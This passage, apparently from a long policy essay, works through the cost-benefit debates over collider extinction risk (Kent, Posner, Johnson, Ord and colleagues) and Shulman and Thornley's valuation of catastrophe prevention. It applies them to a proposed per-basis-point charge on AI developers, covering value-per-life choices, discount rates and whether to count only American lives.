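| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | $830 billion |

### Kent and the 120 expected deaths

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepted the physics but objected to the word "safe". In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had said that bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed the phrase, tightened the bounds tenfold, and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues had concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, with a bound of 2 in a billion a year. If the true risk were as high as that bound, the chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years would be 63 percent.

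Kent multiplied the bound by the number of people at risk. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is an expected loss of 120 lives, and the bound of 1 in 100,000 gives an expected loss of 60,000. He argued that taking the 2 in 100 million chance is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, because a risk-averse society would not prefer the gamble and because killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. He was confident that the US government would never have approved a collider certain to kill 120 members of the public. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's review panel, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. But regulators do the same multiplication whenever they value a small cut in pollution, and it is hard to see why it would be wrong only for colliders.

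Kent distinguished an upper bound on the probability from an estimate of it. The true probability may well be zero, so a charge calculated from the bound is the most that Brookhaven could owe on that evidence. He argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high.

To find an acceptable limit, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people, so the limit is five millionths of an expected death a year. For a population of 6 billion, the same expected loss corresponds to an extinction risk of about 10^-15 a year, or one in a million billion. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, extinction would also prevent 10^17 future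 lives, ten million times as many as it would end. Counting those lives lowers the limit to 10^-22 a year, but this step depends on the total view.

At the reference valuation, a risk of 10^-15 a year carries a charge of only $83. Hardly anyone would cancel an experiment to save society $83 a year, which suggests that the radiation rule is a poor guide to the price of extinction. The rule marks the level of risk below which regulators stop asking for improvements. It was not meant to show how much risk is worth accepting in return for a benefit, and Kent concedes that a cost-benefit analysis might show that 10^-15 is too strict.

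Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser test, which would accept any artificial extinction risk below the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. That would permit $83 million of expected harm a year even if the experiments had no benefit. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die anyway. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly set an even looser limit, saying that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. At today's reference valuation, the charge for that risk is $249 billion. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought that Compton had made the number up.

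### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, included the benefits of RHIC in the cost-benefit analysis in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) sets out the inputs to that analysis. The right-hand column of the table keeps Posner's probability, benefits and costs but uses the reference valuation for the loss.

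| Input | Posner | Reference valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of extinction | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Value per life | $50,000 | $10 million |
| People alive | 6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Allowance for future people | doubles the loss | none |
| Total loss | $600 trillion | $83 quadrillion |
| Total loss, discounted | $500 trillion | $69 quadrillion |
| Expected loss over ten years | $500 million | $69 billion |
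| Research benefits over ten years | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running RHIC | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| **Net result** | **−$100 million** | **−$69 billion** |

Posner suggested, based on these numbers, that the experiment might not be worth running. His figures imply a charge of $60 million a year before discounting. Using the reference valuation raises the charge to $8.3 billion a year, 33 times his assumed yearly benefits of $250 million. RHIC sells nothing, so its break-even risk, as defined earlier, is zero. Taxpayers would pay the charge, and it could influence the decision only if Congress compared it with the value of the science.

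Posner's probability lies between Dar and colleagues' two upper bounds, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million a year. He assumed it for the sake of argument, but he still used a figure from a range of upper bounds as an estimate. The result also depends on whether the probability applies to a year or a decade. *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel's article in the Harvard *Crimson*, gives it as 1 in 10 million per decade. The expected loss would then be $50 million and RHIC would have a net benefit of $350 million, so the published net loss of $100 million requires the yearly figure.

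Including the cost of construction is a more serious problem. Brookhaven had finished building RHIC by 1999, so a decision in 2004 about whether to keep it running should have ignored money already spent. Leaving out the construction costs would very probably have turned Posner's small loss into a gain, but it would not have erased a loss of $69 billion.

The benefits are the least certain number in the analysis, because RHIC's purpose is to find out how the universe works and Posner admitted that he had "plucked" the $250 million from the air. If that figure were right, the collider would break even at a probability of about 1 in 200 million over the decade. The faster supernova bound is four times higher than this break-even probability, and the strictest lunar bound is 250 times lower. Whether RHIC passes the cost-benefit test therefore depends on which bound one accepts.

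Practical Ethics' *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, an Oxford blog post about the LHC, calculates that a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity is worth taking if the experiment otherwise makes every life better by just over one part in a billion. The charge for that risk is one cent per living person. The post mentions the World Wide Web, which came out of CERN, as a benefit that was probably larger than this. A reader objected that most people may live in the far future and gain nothing from the collider, but would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

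### Johnson and the courts' formula

American courts have a formula for deciding how much care is reasonable. In a 1947 case about an unattended barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Eric Johnson, a law professor, asked whether a judge could use the same formula to decide whether to stop the LHC.

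Johnson first treated the end of the world as an infinite loss. Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, had concluded that black holes at the LHC posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". That wording fits a probability of exactly zero, but it also fits one in a trillion. If the probability is zero, Johnson takes the expected loss to be zero and the experiment can go ahead, whereas at one in a trillion the expected loss is infinite and nothing could justify the experiment.

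A finite loss avoids this problem, but Johnson found that it could be almost any size. Valuing 6 billion lives at $5 million each, a figure economists had estimated from wages, gives a loss of $30 quadrillion. Counting $129,000 for each year of life, with 6 billion people alive for the next 5 billion years, gives $3.87 septillion, more than 100 million times as much. American tort law awards no damages for death itself, only for survivors' losses and the victim's suffering beforehand, so the legal loss might be zero if everybody died at once and without pain.

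He also reran Posner's analysis with slightly different guesses, $350 million a year in benefits and $35,000 per life, and the $100 million loss became a $1.1 billion gain. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people, which would have cut the gain to about $950 million. That doesn't undermine his point that Posner's result was a small difference between uncertain numbers.

Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in the case, and that judges should look instead for bias, carelessness and credulity among the scientists. This goes too far, because his own $30 quadrillion figure makes the expected loss $30 billion at Posner's probability, far more than any plausible estimate of the benefits. At that probability, the collider fails a cost-benefit test at any value per life above about $67,000, even if future people count for nothing. The extreme values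 of life, zero and infinity, are also harder to defend than the ones regulators use. Tort law awards nothing for death because a dead person cannot collect, and people who treated the loss of everything as infinite could never accept any risk at all. Johnson's objection is much stronger when applied to the probability, because nobody could say whether "no risk of any significance" meant zero, one in a trillion or one in a billion.

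### Whether a life is worth less when the risk is minute

Posner's $50,000 per life is a hundredth of the $5 million that the wage studies suggested. He had noticed that people do not ask for compensation in proportion to risk. Someone might accept a modest payment for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death but refuse any sum for a one-in-two chance. He conjectured that for very small risks, the payment people demand falls faster than the risk, until they demand nothing. Hemel reports that the philosopher Peter Singer called this "bizarre", but Hemel found it fairly intuitive, since nobody keeps paying for ever better seat belts.

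Johnson replied that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand. Suppose a peach has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying a lethal strain of *E. coli*. The peach is either contaminated or not, and the probability only measures our ignorance. If someone eats a contaminated peach and dies, the death is as bad as if the odds had been one in three. He thought that if people demand less compensation for tiny risks than they should in proportion to the odds, they are making a mistake, and a regulator who adopts their figure repeats it.

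This reply does not quite meet the conjecture, because the VSL prices a risk beforehand and has never measured the badness of death. If people really would accept a minute risk for nothing, an economist would normally say that it does them no harm worth charging for. But the standard theory of choice under risk gives no reason to expect this. Suppose someone with wealth w values being alive at u(w), and values being dead at zero. The payment x that makes up for a probability p of death satisfies:

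**(1 − p) × u(w + x) = u(w)**

For small p, the solution is close to x = p × u(w) ÷ u′(w), where u′(w) is the value of an extra dollar and u(w) ÷ u′(w) is the person's VSL. The VSL doesn't depend on p, so the payment per unit of risk is almost the same at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in a billion. The payment per unit of risk rises steeply when p is large, and at one in two there may be no payment that satisfies the equation, as Posner observed.

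Posner's stated reason also supports Johnson. In the passage that Hemel quotes, people ignore minute risks because of "the difficulty" they have in grasping them. That is an error of perception, and a regulator would not normally charge a polluter less because the neighbours had misjudged the dose.

Valuing lives less when the risk is very small would also be easy to exploit. Suppose a life is valued at $10 million when the risk is one in a million, but at $100,000 when it is one in 100 million. A developer that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in a single release would owe $83 billion. If it could split that risk evenly across 100 releases, it would owe $8.3 million on each, or $830 million in total, for the same expected deaths.

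Applying Posner's $50,000 per life to every risk reduces the loss from extinction to $415 trillion and raises OpenAI's break-even risk from 0.6 to 120 in a million. His conjecture therefore matters about as much for an AI charge as any other choice about the value per life, but the argument for it is poor.

### How far to trust a tiny probability

Most physicists would have said these calculations used the wrong probability. Hemel asked several at Harvard about Posner's figures, and John Huth, the chairman of the physics department, told him the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". Another, Gary Feldman, said risk-benefit analysis is useful only if the risk is not zero.

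CERN's safety review for the LHC had the strongest evidence. By then the main worry was microscopic black holes, which most theorists expected to evaporate immediately if the collider made any. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays have already performed the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about 10^31 across the visible universe. But, as at RHIC, anything made by cosmic rays would move faster than anything made in the collider, and so might pass through the Earth without being stopped. The review therefore also relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and would have been destroyed long ago if those holes were dangerous. It found "no basis for any conceivable threat". It also argued that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because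 its collisions would be about as hot but would leave a lower net density of protons and neutrons to build them from.

If 10^31 natural runs without a disaster meant a probability below 10^-31, the charge would be far less than a cent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why no one should believe a number that small. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that matters also includes the chance that the argument is unsound:

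**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

In this formula, X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound. Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, which raises the charge from $83 million to about $83 billion.

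One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The supernova argument for RHIC's safety has about 30 steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would be unsound about 0.3 percent of the time. The error can be in the theory, the model built on it, or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the theory was fine, but the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

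Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its review. The survival of the Earth and the Moon is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because any observers in a dangerous universe would also find their surroundings intact. They avoided this problem by using the date when the Earth formed. In a dangerous universe, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, which corresponds to a charge of less than $83,000 a year.

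The critics made mistakes too. In 2015 Kent corrected one of his bounds, which he had overstated by a factor of two. Johnson's version of Posner's calculation leaves out the doubling. A commenter on the Practical Ethics post calculated that the LHC would have to more than double all the good in the world to be worth the risk, but withdrew the figure, which was off by a factor of about a billion. None of the three changed his conclusion as a result.

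Ord and colleagues asked what one would have to believe to accept the LHC. If society were willing to bear 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, which they thought too bold to assume without an argument. The allowance of 1,000 expected deaths is itself generous, since at $10 million each they would cost $10 billion, about 11 times CERN's budget for 2008.

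The weak part of this reasoning is the probability of disaster given a flaw. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out about their own bounds that a mistake in the cosmic-ray argument would not make strangelets any more dangerous. The Earth would still be safe unless strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough and had a negative electric charge, and the collider could make them. If each of these four conditions independently had a one-in-100 chance, the probability of disaster given a flaw would be 1 in 100 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would then add only 1 in 100 billion to the risk, and the charge would be $830,000. The conditions are probably not fully independent, since a surprise about quarks could affect several at once, but one in a thousand still looks much too high for the probability of a strangelet disaster given a flaw.

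Ord and colleagues agree that separate arguments help, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for using three, each a backup in case the one before it fails. They also allow for error in their own argument. Even if it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in 10 million. The charge for that risk is about $8 billion.

### Colliders and AI

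Little of the collider literature concerns AI. Johnson mentions artificially intelligent machines once, in a list of technologies that might bring a genuine doomsday case to court. According to Hemel, Posner speculates in his book that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". Collider risk and AI risk involve the same arithmetic and the same difficulty of finding a disinterested judge of the probability. John Ellis, one of the physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 review, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Posner worried that Brookhaven's reviewers wanted the experiment to go ahead, and he cited the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal for a second team whose job would be to prove that it was dangerous. Kapusta replied that physicists enjoy attacking one another's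 calculations and that the committee was fair, though he saw why a lawyer would want two sides.

The main difference is that AI has no natural record from which to calculate a bound on the risk. For colliders, that record comes from the cosmic rays that have struck the Moon for billions of years. Expert opinion also differs. Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried about colliders, whereas the median AI researcher in Katja Grace and colleagues' survey gave a probability of 5 or 10 percent. At that level, allowing for flawed reasoning hardly changes the charge, because a one-in-a-million correction to 10 percent is negligible.

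The chance that a safety case is wrong matters a great deal when a developer claims that its model adds almost no risk. Suppose the safety case puts the added risk at 1 in a billion, for a charge of $83 million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the case is unsound, and the added risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the expected added risk is about 1 in 100,000 and the charge is about $830 billion. These probabilities are invented, and the added risk if the case is unsound is as hard to estimate for AI as it was for colliders. But a regulator who used the developer's figure would collect a ten-thousandth of the expected harm, and could correct most of the error only by finding out how likely the safety case is to be wrong.

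## A US government calculation that counts only American lives

Posner counted all 6 billion people then alive when he weighed the risk from RHIC. A federal agency would normally count only people in the United States, about 4 percent of the world's population. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use that narrower count and still conclude that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Their method also yields a charge on AI developers, which on their most cautious inputs is about 1/130 of the charge at the reference valuation.

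### From a global catastrophe to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if everyone is equally likely to die, each American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. The value of a cut in risk is then:

**value = cut in risk × 5/9 × number of Americans × value per life ÷ (1 + r)^t**

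Shulman and Thornley consider reducing the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and avoid 181,500 expected deaths among 330 million people. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 percent a year, the highest official rate, which reduces it to $646 billion.

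The programme they propose would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Pandemic prevention, such as prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, accounts for about $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise. AI safety and governance gets up to $10 billion. The $400 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points, and the AI spending alone would if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

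The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant, so a 0.1-point reduction would remove about a twentieth of the risk. On these estimates the average American has a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. To make the reduction plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and suppose that the programme prevents a catastrophe in one of them. The assumption is modest, but this thought experiment isn't evidence that the programme would work.

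The evidence is better for pandemics than for AI, which has no comparable record. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to occur about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also try a lower value for survival. American health researchers often cite $50,000 as the most that a medical treatment should cost for each year of healthy life it adds. Updated for inflation and growth since 1995, that threshold would be more than $100,000. At $100,000, the cut in risk is worth $412 billion, slightly more than the programme's cost. At $50,000, the programme as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

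### The charge per basis point

A cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is ten basis points, so the cautious inputs give about $65 billion per basis point. Shulman and Thornley also run a less cautious version with the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points. That version gives a benefit of $8.05 trillion, or $161 billion per basis point. A developer that raised the risk of a global catastrophe by one basis point would therefore owe about $65 billion or $161 billion for the harm to Americans, depending on the inputs.

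The $161 billion figure is the better guide to a charge. Shulman and Thornley chose low values so that sceptics could not accuse them of exaggerating their programme's benefits. If a charge were based on those values and the true values were higher, the developer would pay less than the expected harm.

The table starts from the cautious figure and changes one input at a time until it reaches the reference valuation.

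| Change | Multiplies the charge by | Charge per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs | | $65 billion |
| No discounting, instead of 7 percent for ten years | 1.97 | $127 billion |
| $10 million per life, instead of $7 million | 1.43 | $182 billion |
| Everyone dies, instead of 5 in 9 | 1.82 | $330 billion |
| 8.3 billion people, instead of 330 million | 25 | $8.3 trillion |

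Counting only Americans makes the charge 25 times smaller, and the other three inputs together make it about a further 5 times smaller. With the less cautious inputs, the charge is 52 times smaller in total, and the other three inputs account for only a factor of 2.

Counting only American lives makes an unaffordable charge affordable. If all 330 million Americans die, the cautious inputs give a charge of $117 billion per basis point of risk, and OpenAI's break-even risk rises from 0.6 to 43 in a million. The earlier illustration based on the sceptics' estimate put the charge at $100 billion per model release. Counting only Americans reduces it to $1.4 billion on the cautious inputs, which OpenAI earns in about ten days, or $3.5 billion on the other inputs.

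### Official discount rates since 2023

The official discount rates come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal rules. In its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to show their results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate reflects how people trade consumption now for consumption later, and the 7 percent rate reflects the return on private investment that a rule might displace.

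In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single rate of 2 percent, which EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* credits to leading research and extensive public comment. The rate was lower for effects more than about 55 years away. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the revised circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February.

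EDGI, an advocacy group, reports an objection that the reversal ignored the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which covers how OMB issues such guidance, but the 2003 rates remain in place. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 percent. The rates that OMB (2026) updated in March are for narrower decisions, such as whether to lease or buy, and do not apply to regulatory analysis.

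The next table discounts the value of a basis point of risk at each rate. The first pair of columns starts from the reference valuation's $8.3 trillion. The second pair starts from $127 billion, the undiscounted value at Shulman and Thornley's $7 million per life.

| Discount rate | Everyone, harm in 10 years | Everyone, harm in 30 years | Americans, harm in 10 years | Americans, harm in 30 years |
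|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.8 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $104 billion | $70 billion |
| 3% | $6.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $95 billion | $52 billion |
| 7% | $4.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $65 billion | $17 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2 percent to 7 percent cuts the charge by 38 percent for a harm 10 years away and by 76 percent for a harm 30 years away. Raising it from 2 percent to 3 percent cuts the charge for a harm 30 years away by about a quarter.

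The 7 percent rate is hard to justify here because it allows for private investment that a rule might crowd out, while the harm in this case is deaths, which fall on people directly. Shulman and Thornley also hold the VSL fixed, whereas HHS raises its own as incomes grow, which turns a 3 percent rate into an effective rate of about 1.9 percent. Placing the whole benefit at the end of the decade also lowers the result. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the 7 percent figure would be about $90 billion per basis point instead of $65 billion.

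### The forecasting tournament's probabilities

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, an earlier forum post, applies the same method to forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It converts the superforecasters' probabilities into expected deaths and values each death at $7 million, with a 3 percent discount rate. It estimates the value of a 1 percent relative reduction in risk, which would lower a 0.38 percent risk to about 0.376 percent. The post defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

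| AI risk | Superforecasters' probability | Value of a 1% relative cut, Americans only | Value of a 1% relative cut, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | $8.4 billion | $217 billion |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | $5.9 billion | $154 billion |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | $0.02 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | $3.4 billion | $89 billion |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | $10.5 billion | $275 billion |

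The calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, so its catastrophe figures are lower bounds, as the post acknowledges. This is why preventing extinction by 2100 comes out as worth more than preventing catastrophe by 2100, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe. The value of preventing a catastrophe also falls between 2050 and 2100, even though the probability nearly triples. This is because the calculation places all the deaths at the end of each period, and discounting at 3 percent for 50 more years divides their value by more than four.

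The AI specialists' 3 percent would raise the last row to about $83 billion for Americans and $2.2 trillion for everyone.

The forecasts don't affect the charge per basis point, because dividing the value of a cut in risk by its size removes the probability. For extinction by 2050, the post's inputs imply a charge of about $113 billion per basis point counting only Americans and about $3 trillion counting everyone. For extinction by 2100, the figures are about $28 billion and $720 billion. People who disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone can therefore agree on the charge per basis point, though they would disagree about how many basis points a developer adds.

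A commenter on the post compared the $7 million with the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life by giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. By that standard, a 1 percent cut in total catastrophic risk would have to cost less than $1 billion to be worth a donor's money. This is a sensible test for a philanthropist who can spend the money elsewhere, but it is not a reason to lower the charge, just as the price of a cheap filter did not determine what the factory owed for its soot.

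### Lives outside the United States

In its 2003 circular, OMB told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to people in the United States and to report any effects abroad separately. In *Circular A-4*, Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 circular with the 2023 draft, which widened the analysis to include some effects on noncitizens abroad. Blomquist, an economist who reviewed the draft for OMB, argued that the main analysis should count only US citizens and residents. OMB kept the global view in the final version, but the domestic focus later returned along with the old discount rates.

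The best American precedent for a global count is the social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the harm that a tonne of carbon dioxide does. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included costs to people in other countries, which changed the balance of costs and benefits for power plants, vehicle efficiency and climate agreements. Like extinction risk, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it originates, and most of its victims live elsewhere. The precedent weakened in January 2025, when President Trump's order on energy directed agencies to follow the 2003 circular's guidance on domestic and international effects when they value greenhouse gas emissions (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

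The argument for counting only American lives is stronger for spending than for a charge. If Congress spends $400 billion on preventing catastrophes, Americans pay, and they may reasonably ask what they get in return. A charge would fall on an American company that also endangers people in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, who have no share in its profits. A Pigouvian charge is meant to cover harm to such people, and one that counts only Americans recovers about 4 percent of the harm at the reference valuation.

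The share a domestic count omits also depends on the dollar value assigned to foreign lives. At the income-adjusted values discussed earlier, the world's population is valued at $14 quadrillion. Americans account for $3.3 quadrillion of that at $10 million each, so the domestic charge is about a quarter of the global one.

If every country charged every developer for the risk to its own residents, the national charges would add up to the global one. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about prevention. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, at least on the cautious inputs, but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. Charges are harder to divide among countries than prevention costs, because a country can easily tax its own companies but may struggle to collect from a foreign lab that does no business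 there.

Even a strictly domestic analysis should probably give foreign lives some weight, because many Americans care about them. In *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2011), the law professor David Dana tested the usual assumption that Americans place no value on foreign lives. He ran internet surveys about the harm that climate change does to lives and settlements, and asked separate groups of 66 to 85 people about the United States, Europe, Africa, Asia and, in one survey, Latin America. He concluded that the assumption was untenable. Americans' private donations of more than $1.8 billion after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami also suggest that they value foreign lives.

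The surveys are much weaker evidence about how far above zero the value is. The groups were small, and people tend to promise more than they would actually pay. Answers also change little with the number of lives at stake, and Dana concedes that people may be valuing foreign lives as a category, not one at a time. Small differences in the value matter a great deal because there are about 24 people abroad for every American. If Americans together would pay only 4 percent as much to prevent a foreign death as an American one, the domestic charge would roughly double.

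### The case for leaving out future generations

Shulman and Thornley address much of their argument to longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many longtermists hold the total view and argue that the loss of future lives would be overwhelming. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use this argument, because many people reject its premise and because it would justify too much.

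Counting Kent's figure of 10^17 future lives at $10 million each raises the charge for a one-in-a-million risk from $83 billion to $1 quintillion. A government that took such numbers seriously would sacrifice nearly everything else for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep it in office. Shulman and Thornley suggest that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous fields, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund it all.

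The result depends little on future people. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Their share of the $646 billion is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost of the programme.

They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Both would justify the best measures, such as work on AI safety, and later measures achieve less because earlier ones have already removed part of the danger. In their example, a pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance and a monitoring network would halve the second. The first of these to be adopted removes half a percentage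 point of risk, and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

For things that mainly benefit future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, they would have governments count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. The Justice Department set some precedent for this when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

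The claim that the two policies nearly coincide is persuasive for spending but much less so for a charge. Spending has diminishing returns, so a longtermist government with a far larger budget might not buy much more safety. A charge works by changing what developers do, and counting future people could make it millions of times higher. A developer that could easily afford $1.4 billion for a model release would cancel the release at that price.

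Their appeal to voters also concerns what voters will accept from a government, and does not settle how large the harm is. A longtermist could reply that future people are the clearest example of outsiders harmed by an activity, and that present voters have an obvious interest in ignoring them. But a charge that counted them would be high enough to stop almost any activity with a conceivable risk of extinction, and people alive today would lose the medicines and other benefits those activities bring. Shulman and Thornley's objection that the premise justifies too much therefore applies to charges as well.

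Shulman and Thornley may be too optimistic about how easily cost-benefit analysis could enter catastrophe policy. They describe it as a standard tool that only needs to be extended, and presidents since Reagan have required it for major rules. But under the January 2025 deregulation order, an agency that proposes a new rule must also identify ten existing ones to repeal, and the total cost of new rules in that fiscal year, including repeals, had to be well below zero. A rule whose benefits were 20 times its costs could still have exceeded that limit. The order does not cover direct spending, which is most of what they propose, or a charge that Congress enacts itself.

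### Whether a value built for small risks fits

A common objection to all these figures is that economists designed the VSL for modest choices, such as whether to install a road barrier, and that multiplying it by billions of deaths goes beyond that purpose. Critics add that governments do not follow it consistently even in ordinary cases, since they spend far more per life saved on air safety than on preventing disease, and would probably spend more still to free a few hostages. On this view, the VSL helps a department compare its own projects but has little to do with what survival is worth.

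The objection is weaker than it looks for small changes in risk, because each person's risk can be small even when everyone shares it. The surveys and wage studies behind the VSL often concern a change in risk of about 1 in 10,000, and a one-basis-point change in extinction risk changes each person's risk by the same amount. Cutting the probability of Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers the average American's risk of death by 5.5 in 10,000 over ten years. At $7 million per life, that cut is worth about $3,850 to the average American before discounting, or $385 a year. The sum is substantial, but not absurd for a household that already pays for insurance and a safer car. Inconsistent spending elsewhere is also a reason for the government to use a common standard more often.

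The VSL does not account for everyone dying together. People who accept higher pay for a dangerous job can expect their family and colleagues to survive, and nobody can observe a wage for a risk that would kill their family and colleagues too. Shulman and Thornley think such deaths deserve a higher value. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because it is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest the same applies to nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. That would raise the charge, though neither agency's advice indicates by how much.

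The objection applies more strongly to the less cautious version of their calculation. A cut of 0.5 percentage points lowers each American's risk by about 2.8 in 1,000. In this version, that reduction is worth $8.05 trillion, about a quarter of a year's national output, or $24,400 per person, children included. A family of four would have to value the change at nearly $100,000, which is more than many families could pay.

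## Charles Jones's model: what people would give up when the risk is large

At the reference valuation, the charge for adding 1 percentage point to the probability of extinction is $830 trillion, or about seven years of world output. Valuing lives by national income lowers the charge to $140 trillion, which is still more than a year's output. Both calculations count a 1 percent risk as 100 times as bad as the small risks that VSL studies measure.

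How much people would give up to avoid so large a risk depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer and, if they spend the money on prevention, on how much safety it buys.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The equation that tested Posner's conjecture gives a person's willingness to accept a probability p of death, which is the least they would take for bearing it. A matching equation gives the most they would pay to remove it, where u(c) is the value of being alive at consumption c and death again counts as zero:

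**u(c − payment) = (1 − p) × u(c)**

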